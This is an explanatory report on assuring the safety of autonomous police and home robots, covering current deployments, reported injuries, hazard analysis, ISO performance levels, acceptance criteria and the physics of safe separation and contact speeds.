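# Assuring that autonomous robots are safe for people in policing and in the home

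## Police robots and home robots today, and what it means to assure them

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person steering each movement. Factories have used robots for decades, but most repeat one fixed motion, often behind a fence. Companies and police forces are now putting robots on street corners and in kitchens, where untrained people move around them without a fence. Engineers trained much of the software that controls these newer robots on examples instead of writing it rule by rule. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that such a robot is safe enough for the people near it.

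### Robots on police duty

The best-documented police robots stand at road junctions in Hangzhou, in eastern China. A Reuters report from August 2026, published by AsiaOne as *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), describes them. The robot, called the T2, is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kg and rolls on wheels. SUPCON Information, a local technology firm, makes it and has deployed 15 in the city since May. From 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. the robots move between pre-set positions without remote control and make standard police arm gestures in time with the traffic lights. They use cameras and radar to detect riders without helmets, vehicles over the stop line and pedestrians crossing against the signal, then give a spoken warning. They have no power of arrest. According to Popa (2026), in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, the robot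 sends a record of each violation to a police centre, where a human decides what happens next. *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), from the state newspaper's People's Daily Online, describes a human officer directing rush-hour traffic on one side of a crossing, with a robot on the other.

SUPCON says that nearly 50 of these robots work in about eight cities, and it expects close to 200 by the end of the year. It also claims that the robots have given more than 170,000 warnings, that monthly cases of riding without a helmet and crossing the stop line have fallen by over 40%, and that the robots recognise violations with better than 95% accuracy. Reuters could not verify the company's figures on warnings and violations, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not answer its questions. LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026) cites a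 later police count of over 230,000 violations discouraged since 1 May. It also reports an upgrade that lets the robots turn to follow the traffic, whereas the earlier version watched a single direction and had blind spots.

These numbers all concern the behaviour of road users, and none shows how often a 98 kg machine bumps into a pedestrian or nearly does. The accuracy figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because if one warning in twenty were mistaken, 170,000 warnings would include 8,500 to people who had done nothing wrong.

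Other police deployments are newer or less well documented. NDTV Profit reports that the authorities have opened a robot police station in the Bantian area of Shenzhen, with humanoids, wheeled robots, robot dogs, drones and driverless patrol cars. One humanoid, about 1.38 metres tall and 40 kg, reportedly patrols with human officers. The report relies on other outlets and posts on X, so it is better evidence that the station exists than that the robots have any particular ability, especially that of "detecting suspicious behaviour". Singapore wants humanoids to help with dangerous police work and prison tasks by 2028, according to CNN Indonesia's *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti* (2026). The American record is longer and more mixed. Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) cites a count by the news outlet Proof News of at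 least 21 security robot systems over the past decade, and describes a decline as well as a rise, which suggests that a launch is weak evidence that a robot will stay in service.

### Robots for the home

NEO, a two-legged robot from the company 1X, is the home robot with the most published information. 1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*, lists a weight of 66 pounds (30 kg), a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and a top running speed of 6.2 metres per second. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) puts the price at $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment.

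Customers reserved 10,000 NEO robots within five days of the launch in October 2025, each with a refundable $200 deposit. But in *NEO Factory* (2026), posted on 30 April, 1X said that the robots then leaving its Californian factory were going first to its own staff for testing at home, and it promised the first customer deliveries before the end of the year. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, which cites figures released on 24 September, still lists those deliveries as company plans. A product-liability litigator writing on Mondaq, a legal news site, describes many home humanoids as consumer products already in use, but 1X's own statements do not support that for NEO.

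How much NEO does by itself is less clear. 1X promises early owners "basic autonomy", and for a chore the robot does not know, they can book a session in which a 1X employee guides it remotely. The Mondaq article reports that NEO does 60–70% of its work autonomously and a remote operator in a virtual-reality headset does the rest, but it gives no source and does not say whether the percentage refers to hours, chores or movements. The Wall Street Journal's day with the robot in October 2025 suggests a much lower figure. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, a human operator controlled everything NEO did that day. SmartMania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press trial in which the robot, also under human control, took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water. 1X has released new software since those trials, but no independent measurement has replaced them.

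Figure AI, another Californian company, put its Figure 03 robot into homes for alpha testing in late 2025, according to Mondaq. Alpha testing is an early trial that the maker supervises, well before the product goes on sale. The robot has foam-padded limbs and touch sensors that register a force of about three grams. The article doesn't give its price or weight. Figure has since published results for its Helix 2.5 software, which Market Business News summarises. The robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never been in, tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A version trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. The gain is large, but Figure ran the test itself.

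The Chinese maker Unitree sells the cheapest of the three, the R1, at $4,900. Mondaq reports that shipping began at around the same time and calls the robot "home-capable", but doesn't give its weight, the number in homes or any figure for remote operation. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, the average cost of Unitree's humanoids fell 72% between 2023 and 2025. This matters for safety because lower prices are likely to put more robots in homes, where more people will be exposed to any fault. A fault too rare to notice in a few hundred robots could injure someone every week in a few hundred thousand.

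### How a learned policy moves a robot

A learned policy is software that maps what the robot senses to what it does, and that engineers obtain by training. One widely used kind is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs movements. Suppose the owner says "put the cup in the sink". The software first cuts each camera image into small squares; an image 224 pixels on a side, in squares of 16 pixels, gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. It converts every square and every fragment of the sentence into a list of numbers, and adds the current angles of the robot's joints. A neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, combines these lists into a new one: where each joint should be over the next fraction of a second. NEO's specification lists 75 degrees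 of freedom, or independent ways of moving, so half a second of motion at 30 steps a second would take 15 × 75 = 1,125 numbers. The motors move towards those targets, the cameras take fresh images, and the cycle starts again. In symbols,

a = π_θ(o, l, q)

where o is the images, l the instruction, q the joint angles, a the planned movements and θ the parameters. Training sets θ. Engineers record people steering the robot through a task, compare the policy's output with what the person did, and adjust every parameter slightly to shrink the difference, over and over.

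Makers train their robots in different ways. 1X (2026) describes a "World Model" for NEO that learns first from internet-scale video and then from robot data. The company claims that the model lets NEO attempt tasks involving objects and places the robot has never encountered.

No step in this process produces a rule such as "stop if a child is close". The program contains much the same arithmetic whatever the robot has learned, plus a file of numbers that mean nothing individually. Researchers can trace parts of what a network represents, but not well enough to predict how it will respond to an unfamiliar kitchen. The practical way to find out is to run it, but nobody can run it on every possible input. A single colour image of the size above can take more than 10^362,000 different values. Nearly all of those are static, but the ones that show real rooms are still far too many to try. Engineers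 call it a distribution shift when the situations in use differ from those in training or testing. A policy may cope well with such a shift, but its code gives no assurance that it will.

The consequences of an error depend on what the learned software controls. According to SUPCON, the Hangzhou robot's difficult recognition task is telling whether a rider is wearing a helmet, while its gestures follow the signals and its positions are pre-set. A recognition error therefore mostly produces a wrong warning. In NEO, the learned model controls the arms and legs, so an error can make the robot hit someone or drop a pan.

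### The words safety engineers use

If a pedestrian steps backwards into the path of the 98 kg robot as it rolls to its next position, the *harm* is the injury they could suffer, such as a broken ankle. A *hazard* is a condition or event that can lead to harm, here a heavy moving machine close to someone who has not seen it. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is, so somebody has to decide how to weigh frequent bruises against a very rare death. A *safety function* is a part of the system meant to prevent a particular harm, such as a sensor and brake that stop the wheels when a person is too close.

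The *operating conditions* are the places, people, tasks and circumstances that a safety claim covers. For the Hangzhou robot, they would have to include weather, since strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect its cameras and radar. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated operating conditions. The word "acceptably" is needed because some risk always remains.

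### Why certainty is out of reach

Nobody can show that a robot in an open environment is certain to be safe, because nobody can list in advance everything it will meet there. Factories avoid this problem by closing the environment. Figure's previous robot spent about 1,250 hours moving sheet metal at a BMW plant in 2025, and BMW's account of the pilot, as reported by Market Business News, includes extra safety barriers and partitions. If a sound partition separates a worker from the robot, the claim that the robot will not strike the worker hardly depends on its software. Partitions can't protect people in the same way from a home robot that has to hand them things or a traffic robot that has to stand where they walk.

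Testing reduces uncertainty about a robot's safety but does not remove it. A robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of dropping a pan on each trial would still get through a thousand independent trials without a drop about 37% of the time. A mathematical proof applies only to a model of the robot and its surroundings, while the real robot may have a worn tendon or be standing on a wet floor. 1X also tells buyers that NEO's abilities will grow with every software update, so evidence from tests in spring may not apply to the robot in the house by autumn.

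Small error rates also add up. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of those might be harmless, such as a crooked towel, but judging the robot's safety requires knowing how many could hurt someone.

Engineers can offer a bounded claim rather than certainty. Here is an invented example for a home robot: *in the listed types of home, doing the listed chores with this version of the software, the robot causes an injury needing medical care less than once in a million hours; the evidence supports this with 95% confidence, assuming that the test homes resemble customers' homes.* The limit of once in a million hours is the acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk the robot must be shown to stay below. It is fixed before testing. The 95% confidence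 means that if the true injury rate were at or above the limit, evidence this favourable would turn up at most one time in twenty. That figure does not cover the assumption about the test homes. If customers' homes contain more toddlers than the test homes did, the claim can be false even when the calculation is correct.

The makers' public statements fall well short of this. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) calls NEO "the safest, most affordable, and most capable humanoid on earth", but gives no conditions and no testable rate of harm. Figure's 56% is a better claim because it specifies a setting and a pass mark, but it measures only whether chores were finished. Whether a robot finishes making a bed doesn't show whether it knocked somebody over while doing so.

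### The street and the home compared

Thousands of people pass a traffic robot, most of them in a few seconds. They include children, cyclists and people with poor sight, and none of them agreed to take part. Most can step away, although someone who needs to cross at that junction has less choice. Police teams can monitor the Hangzhou robots from a central platform, and an officer may be standing across the road.

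A home robot spends hours a day with the same few people, and some of them, such as a baby, never agreed to it. The Mondaq article makes the same point about the recording of guests "who never agreed to anything". Unlike a guest, a sleeping child or a bedridden parent cannot leave. Home robots also get less supervision. 1X advertises chores that NEO does while the owner is out, and its remote experts connect only for sessions the owner has booked, so for the rest of the day there may be nobody watching who could stop the robot. The Hindustan Times article expects robots to begin with low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps around the home. That makes commercial sense, but it does not mean that robots are easier to make safe there.

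## Listing the hazards and deciding how much risk is acceptable

A safety claim about a robot starts with a hazard analysis, a written list of what could hurt someone, how badly and how often, and what the maker will do about it. Engineers begin with the intended use, then add foreseeable misuse, which the maker did not intend but could have predicted. Children will try to ride a home robot, and somebody will eventually shove a police robot. *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a robot that was pushed and responded with kicks and punches until several staff restrained it and switched it off. The summary was generated by software, so the details are uncertain, but a maker could easily have predicted the push.

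The engineers then list who may be present, because the same bump harms people differently. An infant on the floor may be out of the cameras' view, and dogs get underfoot. A frail person can break a hip in a fall that would only bruise someone younger. In a packed crowd people cannot step back, and someone resisting an officer or running away is not watching for a robot.

Once the uses and people are written down, the engineers list the hazards, rate each one by severity and likelihood, choose protections and rate the remaining risk. Under ISO 12100, the general international standard on machine risk, they should first make the design safer, then add guards and sensors, and use warnings to the user last. They rate the risk again because a protection may not remove all of it or may create a new hazard. For example, a robot that stops suddenly on a pavement is an obstacle for a blind pedestrian.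 The table shows these steps for two cases, using ratings that are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

| Step | Home robot carrying a hot drink past a toddler | 98 kg patrol robot on a crowded pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Take a mug from the kitchen to the sofa | Follow a set route at walking pace |
| Foreseeable misuse | Parent leaves the room; toddler pulls the robot's arm | People push it, block it or climb on it |
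| Who may be present | Toddler, baby, dog, visiting grandparent | Children, wheelchair users, dense crowds, someone fleeing an officer |
| Main hazards | Spill; mug left within reach; robot falls on the child | Robot knocks someone over, rolls over a foot or pins a person to a wall |
| Rating before protection | Scarring scald, plausible within a year | Broken bone, plausible within a year |
| Protections | Lidded cup; cooler drink; no carrying while a child is near | Low speed; bumper that cuts motor power; covered wheels; no patrols at the busiest times |
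| Rating of what remains | Mild scald, unlikely; a fall onto the child is still possible | Bruise, occasional; a frail person could still fall badly |

Some protections in the home column are more dependable than others. Engineers call a lid an independent barrier because it works even if the robot's learned policy is wrong. The rule against carrying hot drinks near a child works only if the robot recognises the child, so one recognition error removes the protection while the child is nearby.

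Hazard lists also tend to have predictable gaps. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and fewer covered cybersecurity. An engineer who built a hazard list from those studies could easily overlook the risk that a stranger could take control of the robot over the internet.

### Injuries and near misses since 2016

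Past accidents help check whether a hazard list is complete. On 7 July 2016, a K5, a 300-pound (136 kg) security robot about five feet tall, was patrolling the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. It reportedly knocked down a 16-month-old boy and ran over him (Farber, 2016, *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). The boy had no serious injuries (Crowe, 2016, *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). His parents said that the robot did not stop, and that a guard had told them about another child hurt a few days earlier.

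The robot's maker, Knightscope (2016), reported instead that the boy ran towards the machine and it veered left to avoid him. The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* quotes the rest of the company's account, in which the boy ran backwards into the front of the machine, the machine stopped, and he fell. The shopping centre suspended its robots during the investigation. An outsider would need the robot's logs to judge between the two accounts. Even if Knightscope's is accurate, steering away from the toddler did not prevent the collision, so a hazard list for any patrol robot should include a child running backwards.

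A worse injury happened on 12 November 2025 at the science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. A humanoid took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun, and its foot hit a five-year-old girl in the mouth, according to her mother's description of the museum's video in Yangtse Evening Post's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). The girl lost four teeth and needed three stitches. A staff member was steering the robot by remote control, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026), and the museum said he had misjudged the safe distance. The mother says there was no barrier or cordon, and that nobody has shown the family the operator's training records, the robot's logs or an investigation report. The company that ran the show confirms in China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) that Unitree made the robot.

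Several other performances have gone wrong in 2026. In February, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path in Chengdu and knocked over an elderly spectator, causing bruising, according to China Newsweek. On 21 March, a dancing Unitree robot in Shaanxi province hit a boy in the face with its arm, despite a cordon, according to Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (2026). The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, has an entry for 1 June on a humanoid, probably a Unitree G1, that kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial-arts show in Xinjiang. He was not seriously hurt, but NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) reports that his mother complained staff were slow to react. A robot can also cause harm without touching anyone. SOL's *Robô humanoide atinge menina no rosto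 na China* (2026) reports that a woman in her seventies felt unwell and went to hospital in Macau in March after a humanoid startled her in the street.

The restaurant robot, which belongs to the Haidilao hot-pot chain, was dancing for customers in Cupertino, California, when it knocked plates and chopsticks off a table. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) reports that this happened a few weeks before 18 March, after someone accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance. Employees blamed human error, according to ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026). Three servers had to hold the robot back, and The American Bazaar suggests that they may not have known how to work its off switch, if it had one.

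A person was steering the robot in Xiangyang, and the one in Cupertino was replaying set movements. Nobody has established the cause of the Xinjiang kick. These cases are good evidence that people should stay out of reach of a strong robot making fast movements, but they don't help much in estimating how often a learned policy chooses a harmful action. The known precautions are simple. An amusement-park manager told China Newsweek that his staff clear the crowd before any large movement and post a safety attendant as well as an operator. He said the industry has no common standard, so such measures depend on each business's goodwill.

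The lawsuit against Figure AI concerns the harm a robot could do rather than an actual injury. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued on 21 November 2025, claiming that Figure had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports his allegation that impact tests on the F.02, the model before the Figure 03, produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot gashed a steel refrigerator door, to a depth of three-quarters of an inch according to that report but a quarter of an inch according to Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. Figure says that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false. Until a court or an independent laboratory examines the test data, the reported force remains one party's claim.

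### Why few reports of serious injury prove little

In mid-2026 makers of humanoid robots told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed someone. The girl in Xiangyang had lost four teeth and been left with a facial scar more than seven months before, but the Chinese press did not report it until 23 August 2026. The makers may not have known about her injuries, or they may not count them as serious. Either explanation weakens their statement as evidence. Experts quoted by China Newsweek recommend accident-reporting requirements for robots in public places. Without such requirements, an injury becomes public mainly when a family goes to a newspaper or a video spreads.

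Public databases only partly solve this problem, because they depend on the same press reports. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), whose summary is also machine-written, mentions a settlement between the family and the museum operator. Only days earlier, newspapers had reported that the two sides were still arguing over the amount, with one at 20,000 yuan and the other at 150,000.

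There have also been few robots to cause injuries. SOL cites analysts' estimate of about 15,000 humanoid installations worldwide in 2025, and some robots work where they can hardly touch anyone. Mint describes robots made by the American company Agility working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. Suppose, generously, that each of the 15,000 had spent 100 hours among the public, or 1.5 million hours in total. If the true rate were one serious injury per million hours, the chance of no serious injury would be e^(−1.5), or about 22%. If makers heard of only one such injury in five, the chance that they would have heard of none would be e^(−0.3), or about 74%. Makers could then probably say they had heard of no serious injuries, whether or not their robots were safe enough.

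### From a rating to a required performance level

Engineers need to know how reliable each protection must be. For safety functions that depend on a control system, such as a scanner that stops the wheels, many of them use the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, an international standard for machinery. They imagine the hazard without the safety function and choose one of two answers to each of three questions:

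- Severity: is the likely injury slight and normally reversible (S1), or serious, meaning normally irreversible or fatal (S2)?
- Exposure: are people in the danger area seldom or briefly (F1), or often or for long periods (F2)?
- Avoidance: could a person get out of the way under some conditions (P1), or hardly ever (P2)?

The answers determine a required performance level, from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

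| Required level | Answers that lead to it | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| a | S1, F1, P1 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | S1, F1, P2 or S1, F2, P1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | S1, F2, P2 or S2, F1, P1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | S2, F1, P2 or S2, F2, P1 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | S2, F2, P2 | below 10⁻⁷ |

A scald from a hot drink can scar a toddler for life, which gives S2. If the robot carries hot drinks for only five minutes of a four-hour day, exposure is F1. A toddler can't be expected to avoid the spill, which gives P2, and the result is level d. A fall caused by the patrol robot can break a hip (S2), and people surround the robot all day (F2). If they can step aside, the result is again d. If the pavement is too crowded for that, or the person too frail, the result is e, and the safety function must be at least ten times as reliable as the minimum for d. The list of people who may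 be present therefore affects how reliable the safety function must be, and a maker who leaves frail people off it will get a lower level that is cheaper to meet.

A dangerous failure here means losing the safety function when someone may need it, as when a scanner fails to detect a person in the robot's path. Such a failure does not always injure someone. At the highest failure rate allowed for level d, one robot would average a dangerous failure every million hours, or 114 years of continuous running. A fleet of 10,000 robots that each run four hours a day would average one every 25 days. The standard also has requirements for circuit design, including how well the circuits detect their own faults, so a low calculated failure rate alone is not enough to meet a level.

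### Harm when nothing has failed

The performance level covers dangerous failures of the safety function, but not bad choices by a learned policy that works exactly as its engineers built it. Suppose the home robot walks safely around the toddler, puts the hot mug on the edge of a low table and leaves. If the toddler pulls the mug down and is scalded, the injury does not count towards the rate of dangerous failures, because the scanner and brakes worked.

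Haidilao's defence of its robot is an example of this. The restaurant said the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and was doing preprogrammed movements in a tighter space than usual, The American Bazaar reports. A more serious example is a robotaxi in San Francisco, described by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*. Its software misclassified the situation, and the car pulled over instead of staying still, dragging a pedestrian across the street. The decision to pull over caused the harm, so more reliable brakes would not have prevented it.

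Recognition errors can be far more frequent than hardware failures. If a home robot passes a toddler 20 times a day and its software fails to detect the child on one pass in a thousand, it will miss the child about every 50 days, even if its brakes and wiring would run for a century without a dangerous failure. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm that arises without a fault. A robot maker therefore needs an acceptance criterion for the whole machine as well as a performance level for each safety function.

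### Rival acceptance criteria

The simplest criterion is an absolute rate, such as one serious injury per million hours of operation. Anyone can compare a test result with it without first agreeing on what the robot replaces. It suits the patrol robot reasonably well if the hours are spent on busy pavements; otherwise a maker could dilute the rate by running the robot all night in empty streets. Dilution is a bigger problem in the home, where hours of safe work, such as folding towels in an empty room, can hide the risk of a few dangerous minutes. If a robot runs four hours a day, carries hot drinks for five minutes of that and causes serious injuries in no other way, a limit of one per million hours overall allows 48 per million hours of carrying drinks.

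Many people would prefer a robot that is no worse than a competent human. Unlike an absolute rate, this criterion accounts for the precautions a careful adult takes with a mug of tea, such as looking for the toddler first and putting the mug at the back of the counter. But the adult's accident rate is hard to measure. Hospitals can count scalds, but they don't know how many cups people carried without incident, and the result depends on whether the comparison is with an alert parent at noon or an exhausted one at five in the morning. The robot could also spill half as often as the parent and still be more dangerous, if it sometimes falls on the child. The criterion is very strict for the patrol robot, because officers on foot rarely knock pedestrians over, and an officer who does can help the person up. Showing that a 98 kg machine matches a rate close to zero would take a great deal of testing.

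A more lenient test is whether the robot makes people safer than they are now. If a grandparent with shaky hands would otherwise carry the tea, a mediocre robot may pass. In a family that never takes hot drinks into the living room, the same robot adds a hazard. On the street, supporters could point to the fall in violations that SUPCON claims for Hangzhou, and argue that the road injuries prevented outnumber the pedestrians knocked over. SUPCON has not supplied the injury figures needed to support that argument.

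Comparing a robot's risks with the status quo is most convincing when the person at risk is also the one who benefits. Noble Machines, a Californian maker of humanoids for construction sites and mines, told the Wall Street Journal that replacing a person in a hazardous place can be the greatest safety feature. A worker kept away from toxic chemicals benefits directly, but a pedestrian knocked down by a traffic robot gains little if the robot's benefit is that a cyclist elsewhere wears a helmet.

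The last of the four criteria requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The maker has to keep adding protections until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. A lidded cup costs a few dollars, so the home robot should have one even if it already meets every numerical limit. For the same reason, a patrol robot that can slow down outside a school at closing time should do so. ALARP is weak because it doesn't set a numerical limit before testing, and the maker usually estimates the costs. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, addresses this by combining ALARP with fixed risk levels. For the public, its guidance treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as generally intolerable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. It applies ALARP most actively between those levels.

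### Who bears the risk behind a good average

A robot can meet all four criteria while shifting harm from one group of people to another. Suppose that, for every million people who pass a junction, a patrol robot reduces injuries to adults from 10 to 4 but raises injuries to children from 2 to 5. The total falls from 12 to 9, which is better than the status quo, even though injuries to children have more than doubled. In the home, suppose that 15% of customers have a toddler and that every serious injury happens in those homes. An average of one serious injury per million hours across all customers then means about 6.7 per million hours for families with toddlers. Harm can also fall disproportionately on one social group if police station most of their robots in one poor district, or if the robots recognise wheelchair users less reliably than people on foot.

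Rejecting the robot at the junction would spare three children but leave six more adults injured, which is a fair argument for judging it by the average. However, the children did not choose this exchange, and they are less able to get out of the way. The maker could also fix the robot's behaviour around children before deploying it. It can only be held to that if the criterion applies to each exposed group separately. Testing would then take longer, because each group accounts for only some of the hours.

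An absolute limit for each group, with ALARP applied below it, avoids most of these problems. For example, the limit could be at most one serious injury per million robot-hours, counting only hours with people nearby. A serious injury here means a death, a permanent injury or one that needs hospital treatment. The number is illustrative and does not come from a regulator or a standard. It equals the upper edge of performance level d, but it covers injuries from every cause, including bad choices by a control policy that is working as built. It would allow about 0.8 serious injuries a year for 200 traffic robots working eleven hours a day, and about 15 a year, or one in roughly 680 homes, for 10,000 home robots active around people for four hours a day. Many parents would find that rate too high, yet showing with 95% confidence that the robots meet even this limit would take about three million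 hours of testing without a serious injury.

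## Limiting the harm of contact, stopping and falling

Makers can't repeat three million hours of testing for every software update, so they also need protections that work when the learned policy produces a dangerous action. A light robot hits with less energy than a heavy one at the same speed, whatever its software does. Soft covering spreads a blow over a larger area and makes the force build up more slowly, and a weak motor can't crush a hand. A separate circuit can cap the motors' speed, and a separate scanner can trigger a protective stop when someone comes too close. These are independent barriers only if the policy can't override them, so a learned habit of moving slowly near people doesn't count.

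### Keeping a distance

A robot that always stops before anyone reaches it cannot hit them. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, has a formula for the distance this takes, and Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, give guidance on applying it. The specification's content is now part of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The gap between the person and the robot must never fall below

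S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

In the table's example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m |
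| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.2 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.2 m together with Z_d and Z_r |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | included above |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | included above |
| S_p | Minimum distance | 1.3 m |

The braking distance is half of 1.0 × 0.4 because a robot that slows steadily averages half its starting speed.

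The person accounts for 0.8 m of the total, so slowing the robot helps less than one might expect. At 0.25 m/s, with a stopping time of 0.1 seconds, the robot would still need about 0.56 m. If a robot half a metre wide meets someone in a hallway one metre wide, the gap between them as they pass is a few centimetres, even if the robot keeps to the wall. Under the separation rule, the robot has to stand still until the person has gone, and it is in the way while it waits. The rule would also prevent it from ever handing anyone a cup. If someone steps out of a doorway half a metre ahead, they are already closer than the rule allows.

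The walking speed is also an assumption. It matches ISO 13855, the standard on placing sensors and guards, but BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024) notes that the standard does not cover running, jumping or falling. A child running at 3 m/s would raise the minimum distance from 1.3 m to 2.0 m. For the reaction time, engineers must use the software's worst-case running time, including the effects of hardware faults, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. If a neural network does the detecting, it may also miss the person altogether. A scanner that stops the robot for any object avoids this problem, but it also makes the robot stop often for chairs.

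### How fast a robot may touch someone

Where a robot cannot keep its distance, its speed has to be low enough for a collision to be tolerable. ISO/TS 15066 treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, the spring being the person's flesh. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit from this model step by step. When the robot hits, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the force is at its highest, and the spring has absorbed an energy of ½μv², where v is the speed of impact and μ is the reduced mass:

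μ = (m_robot × m_body) / (m_robot + m_body)

A spring of stiffness k under a force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

v = F / √(μk)

For an adult chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the specification's values: 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a maximum force of 140 N. That force is for sustained contact. For contact shorter than half a second the limit doubles to 280 N. With a 98 kg robot, the weight of the Hangzhou traffic robot, μ is 98 × 40 / 138 = 28.4 kg, and

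v = 280 / √(28.4 × 25,000) = 0.33 m/s

This is about a quarter of walking pace. The specification's simplified rule gives 0.38 m/s because it counts only half the robot's moving mass, plus any load. Halving the mass makes sense for an arm on a fixed base, since the parts near the base hardly move. But all of a wheeled robot moves, so 0.33 m/s is the better figure.

The result depends heavily on what the robot hits and whether the person can move away. The table applies the same formula to the same robot.

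| Contact with the 98 kg robot | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| Forearm, free to move | 1.14 m/s |
| Chest, free to move | 0.33 m/s |
| Chest, free to move, struck by a corner of 1 cm² | 0.28 m/s |
| Chest, pinned against a wall, using the 280 N limit | 0.18 m/s |
| Chest, pinned against a wall, using the 140 N limit | 0.09 m/s |

The corner gets a lower limit because the specification caps pressure as well as force. A pinned chest has two rows because the specification is ambiguous about what counts as brief contact. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how engineers interpret the specification, finds that one passage of the specification defines brief contact by whether the body part can recoil and another by how long the force lasts. Zanella and colleagues recommend the stricter limit wherever a robot could trap someone, which in the hallway means 9 cm per second. Limiting speed is only part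 of the protection, because a robot that keeps driving its wheels keeps pressing. Its motors must also be too weak to push with more than 140 N, or the robot must cut their power within half a second.

A common rule of thumb for safe speed is too lenient for such a heavy machine. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a mode in the final draft of the revised ISO 10218 that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. By the formula, a 98 kg robot that pins a person's chest at that speed would exert a peak force of about 390 N.

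Stopping the robot when it detects a collision doesn't solve this either. In the worked example of the free chest, the force peaks about 0.05 seconds after first contact, which is half the reaction time assumed earlier. The same framework paper cites experiments in which stopping on contact came too late to reduce the first spike of force much. Stopping still helps when a person is pinned, because it ends the pressure that follows the spike.

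Padding works from the first instant of contact because it lowers the stiffness k. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, a 2022 paper, compared calculated speed limits for robot arms with measured collisions. At one test position, including the soft skin in the calculation raised the permitted speed from 0.26 to 0.35 m/s, and the new values were generally more accurate when the arm wore the skin. But padding has to be thick to allow much more speed. NEO weighs 30 kg and walks at 1.4 m/s, while the formula allows an unpadded robot of that weight only 0.43 m/s against an adult chest. To make 1.4 m/s acceptable, the padding would have to squash by about 11 cm. This estimate treats the robot as one solid lump, so it overstates the padding needed for a blow from a light arm but is about right for a robot that walks into someone.

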